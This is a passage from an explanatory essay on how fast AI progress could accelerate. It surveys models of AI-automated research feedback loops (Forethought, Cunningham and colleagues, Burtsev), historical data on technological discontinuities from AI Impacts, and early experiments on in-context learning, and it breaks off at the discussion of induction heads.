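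This supports an unusual form of the jump reading, in which the sudden gain comes from replacing one kind of learner with another. A trend line fitted to language models could then stay straight until the replacement overtook them. The gradual improvement of today's systems at learning new tasks would also be poor evidence about when the jump will come.

The weak point is the claim that so little work separates the first impressive results from superintelligence. Byrnes compares the new learner to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that started from random play. Once it reached the level of a skilled human, it needed little extra work to surpass everyone. Greenblatt, however, estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman level at Go takes something like 30 to 300 times as much computation. An early version of Byrnes's algorithm might also need 1,000 times as much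 computation as a brain. In that case, someone would first run it on a huge cluster, and later gains in efficiency would take time.

Another objection is that evolution keeps changes that help at each stage, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of several innovations that were useful separately. If there are 20 of them, researchers might build something impressive after finding eight and need years for the rest. Byrnes replies that a partial version wouldn't do anything language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was almost finished. His reply holds only if researchers can't combine the partial versions with language models to get something better than either. Byrnes doubts they can, because he thinks language models already use the parts of the brain's design that would help them.

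### Useful weaker versions

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes a general form of this objection. It argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI first, and that this weaker version would already change the world a great deal. Applied to learning, the argument implies that before any system learns a job in a week, another will learn it in several months or from ten times as many examples, and companies will use it wherever examples are plentiful. In the office with 1,000 tasks, the cost of teaching would fall in many small steps, and the 400 tasks in the backlog would come within reach over several years.

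Christiano argues against a jump, but he still expects acceleration, so his view is close to the rising-rate reading. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling already means growth of about 19% a year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

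Christiano's argument depends on weaker versions being useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of sudden takeoff, denies that they must be. In their 2021 discussion of Christiano's essay, he gives the examples of nuclear piles and the Wright brothers' prototypes, where earlier versions existed but may have had no practical use. In a pile of uranium just below the critical size, a chain reaction dies out rather than sustaining itself at a slightly smaller scale.

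Christiano's argument seems stronger for most measures of learning. A system that needs 200 examples where a person needs 20 is still useful for any task with 200 examples. Lasting learning might be different, because a system can pick up errors as well as skills. A reader of the interview with Byrnes proposed that a million copies of a model could each gather a week of experience, which developers would then use to train its successor. Byrnes replied that the copies would make mistakes, training would lock them in, and they would lead to more mistakes, making the model dumber over time. Another reader answered that this might not happen if the copies did real work, such as running experiments and having people review the results, and developers trained the successor on the outcomes.

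A made-up example illustrates how this could create a threshold. Suppose a system has 1,000 sound skills, that using them adds 3% a month, and that forgetting and locked-in errors destroy 4% a month. The total shrinks by 1% a month, leaving about 550 skills after five years. If better checking cuts the loss from 4% to 2%, the total grows by 1% a month and reaches about 1,800 after five years. A modest and perhaps gradual improvement has turned decline into exponential growth. The threshold exists only because the system gains new skills in proportion to those it already has. If it instead gained a fixed 100 skills a month and lost 2% of its total, it would settle at 5,000 skills, and halving the loss would raise that ceiling to 10,000. Yudkowsky's comparison with the nuclear pile therefore fits learning best where the skills a system has learned already help it learn more.

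### Data, feedback and the pace of practice

Better learning can also run into limits that have little to do with the learner. Patel gives several reasons he expected slow progress on agents that use a computer as an office worker does. The agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly. Developers also have no collection of recorded computer use comparable to internet text. He quotes the company Mechanize, which compared this to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. Even ideas that look simple afterwards can take a long time to develop, and he notes that two years passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1.

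Feedback becomes scarcer as tasks get longer. If a system only finds out whether it succeeded, a month-long project gives it one piece of information per month. Running 1,000 copies in parallel gives 1,000 results, but they all arrive at the end of the month, so no copy can apply a lesson to its next project any sooner. Pooling therefore helps most with tasks that finish quickly. Slow feedback lowers k for long tasks, and it lowers a if each new task is slower to practise than the last. This could cancel the effect of transfer. A learner that needs fewer attempts is held back less, though it still has to wait for each result.

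Greenblatt thinks these are problems of degree. In his reply to Patel, he suggests that people learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. Current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Developers can also compensate with artificial practice environments, more computation and far more data than any person sees. He expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning from few examples, which would add a separate feedback loop through research.

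Even Patel expects learning ability to arrive in stages. He thinks companies will release a broken early version of continual learning long before one that learns as well as a person, and in June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a human by 2032. By December he was comparing continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 had shown to be powerful in 2020 and which developers were still improving five years later. He also expected competitors to copy any breakthrough quickly. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, also describes a gradual path in a comment on Patel's June essay. Developers would retrain a model on recent work experience every week, and later every day, until they had more elegant methods. The two disagree by about four years on the date, mainly because the co-author expects AI to speed up the research.

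If the learning rate in the model with a = 0 climbs steadily from 20 new tasks a year to 40 over five years, instead of doubling overnight, the yearly gains are 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38, then 40 every year after that. A forecaster who saw only the first five years might expect the rate to keep rising, even though what the system has already learned never makes it better at learning.

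## Theory: when AI research done by AI speeds itself up

Better AI can also speed up progress by helping people build the next AI. This feedback loop and the fast learning of individual tasks can each occur without the other. A model that forgets everything between sessions can still write faster training code, as long as the developer keeps the code. A system that learns any office's filing rules from three corrections might do little for AI research if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Levels of AGI makes a claim about learning new skills, so an acceleration caused by automated research wouldn't confirm it. But the research loop is the best-developed theory of how the rate of progress could keep rising.

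### The intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

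His argument leaves out the size and timing of each improvement. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 points better, and each later gain is half the previous one. Every machine designs a better machine, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further ability a system gains by investing in its own computers and algorithms. He observed that hardly anyone had tried to formalize Good's argument. Later models do this by comparing the growth of the research workforce with the growing difficulty of research.

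### The condition for acceleration

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a future in which AI does all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Software here means everything except the hardware, including training methods and data. A doubling of software quality is any improvement that adds as much research capacity as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same hardware.

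The study illustrates the loop with one AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and progress has slowed. If it takes three papers, they need only a month and a half. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

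Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In suitable units, with S for software quality and E for cumulative effort,

S = Eʳ

To double S, researchers have to multiply E by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. The research workforce is also twice as large, so the time needed changes by a factor of

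2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

In the table below, the first doubling takes 30 days.

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings (days) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | 6 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73, 98 | 4.4 years |

At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinite software quality after about nine months. Physical limits would reduce r before then, though nobody knows how far away they are. The equation is the same as the earlier one for task learning, with software quality in place of the number of tasks and a = 2 − 1/r. This means a is above 1 whenever r is above 1.

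The formula assumes that ten researchers achieve in one month what one researcher achieves in ten months. In practice, people working in parallel duplicate effort and get in each other's way. If doubling the workforce raised the pace of research by only 41%, the time ratios for r = 1.2 and r = 0.7 would be 0.94 and 1.16. Both are closer to 1, but r = 1 still separates acceleration from slowdown.

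Progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the computers needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected this to reach many millions within a few years. It guessed that such a workforce might cut the doubling time for software efficiency from about six months to one or two. With r = 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software efficiency would improve about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought very roughly puts the recent yearly gain at 64-fold, including better and more plentiful hardware. However, the first systems to match experts might need thousands of seconds of computation for each second of expert thinking. In that case, ten million copies would initially do the work of only a few thousand people.

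### Estimating r

Forethought estimated r by comparing past improvements in AI software with the growth in research effort, using the number of researchers as a rough measure of effort. The computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That figure leaves out many improvements that developers make after the main training run. The cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months for software efficiency. At that rate, r would be 1 if cumulative research effort also doubled every six months, and 2 if it took a year to double.

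Forethought's best guess for r was between 1 and 4, which it reduced to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for hardware staying fixed. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress soon fades. At 2, each takes 29% less time than the last. The study favours acceleration, but its range also allows for a slowdown. The formula may also be wrong, since the evidence for a constant r is mostly indirect, such as the steady fall in the price of solar panels as manufacturers produced more of them. Forethought acknowledges that a mistake here could overturn its analysis.

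Training time is another obstacle, because even an enormous workforce has to wait for each new model to finish training, which can take months. Forethought responds that better algorithms also shorten training. If a run takes four months and training efficiency doubles, developers can train an equally good model in two months. But they can't also use that gain to train a more capable model, so shortening the development cycle leaves less of the improvement for capability.

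### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Full automation hasn't happened yet, so r alone can't show how strong the loop is now. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a group of economists, built a model that also covers AI that only assists human researchers. They ask when progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

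(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency) > 1

The first factor plays the same role as r. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The product describes one cycle of the feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, which adds research effort and so improves the algorithms further.

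Based on earlier studies, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each tripled every year, which implies a return to research of about 1. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points on the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must increase research effort enough to triple efficiency again, which requires about 15% more effort per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

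Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, based on a survey in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. They spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit, and Opus 4.8. They conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

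The comparison between 9% and 15% is fragile. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research by the same amount. But 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the rate would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the return to research. It falls to about 8% with a return of 2, the top of Forethought's range, and rises to about 31% with a return of 0.5. In a note on the July version of the paper, published by METR (2026), two of the co-authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

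A test by METR suggests that the returns to automated research can fall quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work on this task costs an estimated $2,500 per 1% of improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples and takes the low-hanging fruit. However, The Decoder reports that the agents started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, so many of the easy gains had gone. Agents might do better in a newer area of research.

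AI may also help with some parts of research much more than others, which could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. The total can't fall below 50 units, so efficiency can at most double. Progress would speed up while that process improved and then return to its old pace, which is the jump reading.

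Even a lasting acceleration might be confined to work that computers can check easily, such as optimising code or proving theorems. Systems could then improve quickly at some tasks without getting much closer to the next general level. Cunningham and colleagues think automated researchers may be good at raising benchmark scores but less good at finding methods that let models learn efficiently in new environments. But they also consider that a narrow system, while being used to raise benchmark scores, might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps updating a model's weights during use. The research loop would then produce the learning ability that *Levels of AGI* predicted would speed up progress.

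### Whether cheap research labour can replace compute

The main dispute is whether a huge supply of automated researchers could make rapid progress without a matching supply of computers for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computation on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If automation made research labour a thousand times more plentiful and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computation for testing ideas.

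A bottleneck limits how much AI can speed up research. For example, researchers on a ten-week project might spend seven weeks thinking and writing code and three waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project takes 3.7 weeks, a speed-up of 2.7 times. Even if AI does that work instantly, the project still takes three weeks, so the speed-up can't exceed about 3.3 times.

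The cap disappears if extra thought can reduce the need for experiments, for example by helping researchers choose better ones or design smaller ones. In the hypothetical cases below, labour and compute start out equally important, and compute stays fixed.

| Research labour, relative to today | Research output if labour replaces compute fully | If it replaces compute partly | If it replaces compute poorly |
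|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 500.5 | 32 | 1.998 |
| Upper limit | none | none | 2 |

In the partial case, output is the square root of labour. Doubling software quality doubles the AI workforce but raises research output by only 41%, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. In the last column, output can't double, and acceleration eventually stops whatever r is. The ability to substitute labour for compute could therefore matter more than the exact value of r.

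Forethought points out that better algorithms have also reduced the computation that experiments need. If training efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given quality, so the supply of experiments grows along with the workforce. This depends on researchers being able to learn what they need from small models. If an idea has to be tested with, say, a hundredth of the computation used for the largest model, a fixed stock of chips allows the same number of tests however efficient the algorithms become.

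There is little evidence on how easily labour can substitute for compute in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of the two and got inconclusive results. They also report that Gundlach and colleagues found larger gains from recent algorithms at large scale, with efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Better algorithms might therefore help little without more compute. But developers may have favoured algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, they would have a stronger reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs.

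A direct test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could at least ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Faster learning also matters to this dispute, because a system that learned more from each experiment would need fewer experiments.

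Compute can also grow, because more capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. This feedback loop could relieve the bottleneck, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work more slowly than the one in which AI improves algorithms. Power supplies, construction and local opposition to data centres could slow it further.

### Acceleration that starts and stops

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what happens when the loop gets stronger for a while and then weaker. His measure is a reproduction number:

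R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1. For example, R is 0.75 when a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2.

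Extra staff or chips can speed up progress without changing R, as long as they don't change those three quantities. The length of the development cycle limits how fast improvements can build on each other. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, small gains can double at most every six months, no matter how much research is done.

Burtsev compares four scenarios with a baseline in which AI doesn't help with AI research. Capability starts at 0 in 2026 and can approach 1, the limit of the current research approach. He places AGI at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which performs substantially better than AGI on the same tasks, at 0.8. The value of R in the third column follows from his formulas.

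| Scenario | a | R on reaching AGI | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.12 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 0.74 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev set the baseline to match expert surveys that put AGI around 2050, and nobody has directly measured the quantities that differ between the scenarios. The time savings in the last column also depend heavily on the baseline, in which progress slows so sharply that the step from AGI to ASI takes three times as long as the much larger step from today to AGI.

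In the smooth-scaling scenario, R stays below 1 throughout, so the feedback never amplifies itself, but ASI still arrives 22 years earlier than in the baseline. In the weak scenario, R rises slightly above 1 as developers get better at using AI-generated research, then drops back below 1 before AGI as further progress gets harder. The time saved then isn't lost afterwards. If a new research approach raised the limit, R could rise again and start another fast period.

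Several companies can also sustain acceleration together even if none could alone. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Their combined R is 1.1, so an improvement at either one grows as it passes between them.

Forecasters can't infer R from a rising capability score, because the result may look like ordinary acceleration when R first passes 1. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring whether each gain in AI research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next one.

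## History: how often progress has jumped

Large jumps are uncommon in the history of technology, but not so rare that a forecaster can ignore them. The most thorough search for them is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

### How AI Impacts found and measured jumps

Researchers at AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies whose progress might have jumped (*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*). They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt steps. They then looked for historical data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

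The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose the record on some measure was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at that rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if, in their judgment, it clearly departed from an established trend.

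They found 39 large jumps, of which 14 were robust. Ten events produced those 14: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a jump in progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the power of explosives per kilogram rose from about 0.5 to 2 times that of TNT over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times in 1945. At the old rate of two doublings per thousand years, the roughly 11 doublings from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* used more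 detailed data and estimated about 7,000 years.

The same study found no clear jump in cost. An extra nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT alone, without the rest of a conventional bomb, cost about $10,500. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this may be because people search harder for small improvements on the measures they care about most.

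In the superconductor case, faster progress followed the jump. A superconductor conducts electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* found that the record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year before a new ceramic raised it from 35 kelvin in 1986 to 93 in 1987. That rise would have taken about 141 years at the old rate, so it put the record 140 years ahead of the old trend. From 1986 onward, the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old rate. That average seems to include the 1987 jump, which would overstate the later pace, but other materials had reached about 125 kelvin by 1988.

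### Jumps and lasting changes of rate

Grace found that the rate of progress changed fairly sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. Some of the changes were very large.

| Trend | Turning point | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight airspeed record | 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record | soon after the first jet-propelled car | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
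| Books produced in Western Europe | soon after the printing press | doubling every 104 years | doubling every 43 years |
| Brightest artificial light | 1940s | about 0.5% a year | about 90% a year |

Grace infers that after a jump there is a good chance of further fast progress, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If she is right, it would favour a lasting rise in the rate of progress over a one-off jump. But the method creates some of this pattern by itself. The researchers recognised a new, faster trend only at its third point, so the first two records after a change of rate could both count as jumps. If the rate rises 14-fold and the next record comes two years later, that record represents 28 years of progress at the old rate and counts as a 26-year jump, even if progress was smooth throughout.

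Some jumps were also followed by decades without further progress. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the superexponential curve that Royal Navy warships had been following. That curve pointed to infinite size in the late 1860s, and Grace's impression is that little happened for a while after that date. The warships are a rare historical example of a growth rate that kept rising, though it eventually stopped rising.

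### What the base rate shows

On average, each trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years. If a hundred AI measures each jumped independently at that rate, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one jump within ten years, but only a 1% chance for any particular measure. A jump on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a jump on a broad scale of capability levels.

Because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to jump, the share with a large, robust jump (12 of 38, or 32%) is a loose upper bound for technology in general. But the count misses some jumps, because the researchers could only study trends with numerical data and excluded jumps from unclear trends. The fall in book prices after the invention of printing didn't qualify, for example. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objects that people can also hide a jump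 by picking a convenient measure and period.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* avoids the first problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged each one mostly by reading its Wikipedia article, found big jumps in 12 (24%), and guessed that four (8%) would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. These quick judgments probably find too many jumps. AI Impacts also investigated eight of the 50 technologies. The author rated seven of them as plausible big jumps, but AI Impacts found jumps in only three.

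The number of jumps also varied with what was measured. Sixteen trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.3 for six trends in how well products did their main job. A general capability level is more like the second kind of measure, which suggests smoother progress, though six trends are very few.

Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) nevertheless calls 2012 a discontinuity in image recognition, because deep learning arrived that year. These findings are compatible, since AI Impacts put the 2012 winner, AlexNet, a few years ahead of a trend that covered only two years. Ten years is a very coarse threshold for AI, because a jump of even three or four years could upset most forecasts.

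### Reasons AI might be an exception

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews arguments that AI progress is more likely to jump than progress in other technologies. It finds none of them convincing but leaves the question open. The argument from evolution needs a longer discussion, and the table covers the others.

| Argument for a jump | Reply | Verdict |
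|---|---|---|
| More hardware could bring outsized gains, as larger brains seem to have done | Developers would already be using that hardware | Weak, but further research could change this |
| AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common and rarely become dominant | Reply holds for now |
| Intelligence may rest on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare | Weak |
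| Developers can run many copies of the first AGI | The copies replace slightly worse software that also had many copies | Confused, unless something else jumps first |
| Finding a design takes far more computation than running it, so many copies could run at once | The previous reply applies here too | Weak, though a stronger version may exist |
| AGI could start high on an entirely new measure | An important new ability would also show up on older, broader measures | Unlikely |
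| AlphaZero may have been a jump in playing several games | One case would say little about others | Not investigated |
| A system that matches people at their best skills will far exceed them at others | Technology usually assists people before it replaces them | Reply seems successful |
| A small technical gain can cross a threshold of value | Developers spend more to reach such thresholds, which offsets the gain | Weak |
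| Value jumps when AI overtakes people | People differ in skill, and tasks differ too | Weak |

Several of these replies rely on jumps being rare. The review came before the 2020 count, after which Grace said jumps were more common than she had thought. AI Impacts also said that quantitative models could strengthen the feedback argument. Such models now exist, but some of their estimates imply acceleration and others imply slowdown.

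The first transatlantic flights show how a threshold can turn gradual progress into a jump. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until they could fly far enough. When they first crossed in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. AI learning could follow the same pattern if systems get steadily better at picking up skills on the job before they can retain them long enough to be useful.

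### The argument from human evolution

Human and chimpanzee lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans build cities and rockets. Evolution seems to have made a fairly small change to an existing kind of brain, and an enormous increase in achievement followed. A small change to AI systems might likewise lead to a large jump in what they can do. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises Yudkowsky's related point that, by measures such as the number of neurons, the gap between mice and chimps is immense and the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial.

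One reply from AI Impacts is that natural selection favoured short-term physical and social success, rather than skill at mathematics or engineering. Humans may not have been disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. Someone breeding apes for human-like achievement might have produced somewhat less capable versions of people with chimpanzee-sized brains. AI developers do aim for useful abilities, so they should find the intermediate versions. This agrees with Christiano's view that weaker versions come first.

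This reply is less convincing for abilities that developers don't train or test. If they choose models using tests that don't require lasting learning, a system could remain poor at it while becoming very strong at other things. A fairly small change might then make a large difference. This becomes less likely as more developers work on lasting learning directly.

The other reply is that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to group intelligence, which innovations such as language made possible. Suppose each generation of a group discovers ten techniques and passes on 90% of what the previous generation knew. The group's knowledge levels off at 100 techniques. If language raises the share passed on to 99%, the limit rises to 1,000, although nobody has become more inventive. The rise is slow, as the group gains only nine techniques in the first generation and has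 about 670 after a hundred generations.

On this account, a small biological change can still have huge effects, but it has them by changing how knowledge lasts and spreads. AI Impacts currently considers the argument from evolution weak. It would take the argument more seriously if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes at particular mental skills, and if those skills, rather than the sharing of innovations, explained most of human success.

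Cultural learning is the closest historical parallel to the claim about AI, and it fits a lasting rise in the rate of progress better than a sudden jump. People had language long before they had cities. In Grace's data, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Egyptian pyramids reached 146.5 metres in about a century. The printing press, which made knowledge much easier to share, came shortly before a lasting rise in the growth rate of book production. Book production measures copying, however, and new knowledge may not have grown at the same rate.

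The parallel with early humans is imperfect in two ways. First, AI could benefit from better learning much sooner than early humans did, because a new copy of a model has everything in its weights from the start, while a child needs years to absorb what adults know. Second, AI already has a way to accumulate knowledge, which early humans largely lacked before culture. Language models train on a vast written record, and developers carry code, data and methods over from one model to the next. Lasting learning would mainly add lessons that nobody has written down, such as how a particular office handles its exceptions. Those lessons could be very valuable, but adding them would probably be a smaller change than the arrival of culture was.

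### How long AI took to cross the human range

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). That estimate runs from 1957, when a program probably played at a beginner's rating of 800, to 2006, when the best program's rating passed the best human's. Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning a match doesn't prove a higher rating. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives more than 30 years for Go.

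AI Impacts published similar estimates for other tasks. The draughts dates come from its *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, and the dates for the video game StarCraft come from Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covers labelling photographs.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years |
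|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (strong professional, not clearly superhuman) | about 20 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain. Its beginner level is the median score of five people (the researchers and some friends), and its top level is the score of the better of two trained annotators. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* points out that for some other tasks, testers compared programs only with experts, which makes the crossing time hard to measure. Each of the five systems in the table was also built for a single task, so they give little evidence about a system that can learn new tasks by itself.

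A system can cross the range of human ability quickly without its progress speeding up. Suppose an ordinary person scores 1,000 on some absolute scale, the best person scores 1,020, and a system starts at zero and gains 10 points a year. It takes a century to match the ordinary person and two more years to match the best. On a scale like the one in *Levels of AGI*, where the steps from Competent to Superhuman all fall between those two people, the system would appear to make little progress for a century and then advance rapidly, even though its rate of progress was constant. If the best person scored 1,400 instead, the crossing would take 40 years.

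AI can cross the human range quickly because the range is narrow or because progress speeds up, and comparing the pace inside the range with the pace outside it helps tell which. Chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 a year from then until 2020. The early ratings are rough, but there is no sign that progress was unusually fast or slow within the human range. *Performance Trends in AI* measured progress in image recognition by the logarithm of the error rate and found it roughly steady from 2010 to 2016, apart from the jump in 2012. By that measure, the three-year crossing was due more to a narrow range than to faster progress after 2012.

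The width of the human range depends on the task. A commenter on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that human abilities, measured on absolute scales, often differ only two- or threefold. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites wider gaps, such as a tenfold difference in output between the most and least productive researchers in a laboratory. It also cautions against using the similarity of human brains to predict how quickly AI will cross the range. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean an engineer could easily improve a working one.

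## Training experiments: whether abilities appear suddenly

AI researchers can find out when an ability appears by training many models of different sizes and testing copies of each saved during training. Several groups have done this since 2020, for abilities in general and for the ability to learn from examples. Some of the changes they found were abrupt, though part of the abruptness came from how they scored the models.

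### Learning from examples in GPT-3

Until about 2020, developers usually taught a language model a new task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested in-context learning as an alternative. They trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (weights) and called the largest GPT-3. Without changing its weights, they gave each model tasks with no examples, one example, or as many as would fit in its input, typically 10 to 100.

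Larger models generally benefited more from examples. Across 42 benchmarks, average scores rose steadily with model size without examples, and faster with them. In one test, the models had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with only a description of the task, 45% with one example and 67% with 100. Its training text probably contained few puzzles of this kind, so Brown and colleagues thought it was learning the task from the examples. For more ordinary tasks, they left open whether models learn something new or recognise a task from their training.

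Scores on most of the word puzzles rose fairly smoothly with model size, but arithmetic scores did not. The model with 13 billion parameters got two-digit additions and subtractions right only about half the time, and scored below 10% on every other kind of arithmetic problem. GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. GPT-3 was about 13 times as large as the next-largest model, and Brown and colleagues trained no models between those sizes, so we can't tell from their results whether arithmetic scores jumped suddenly or climbed steeply across that range.

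### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies 34 transformers, the type of neural network used in most language models, to find the mechanism behind in-context learning. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

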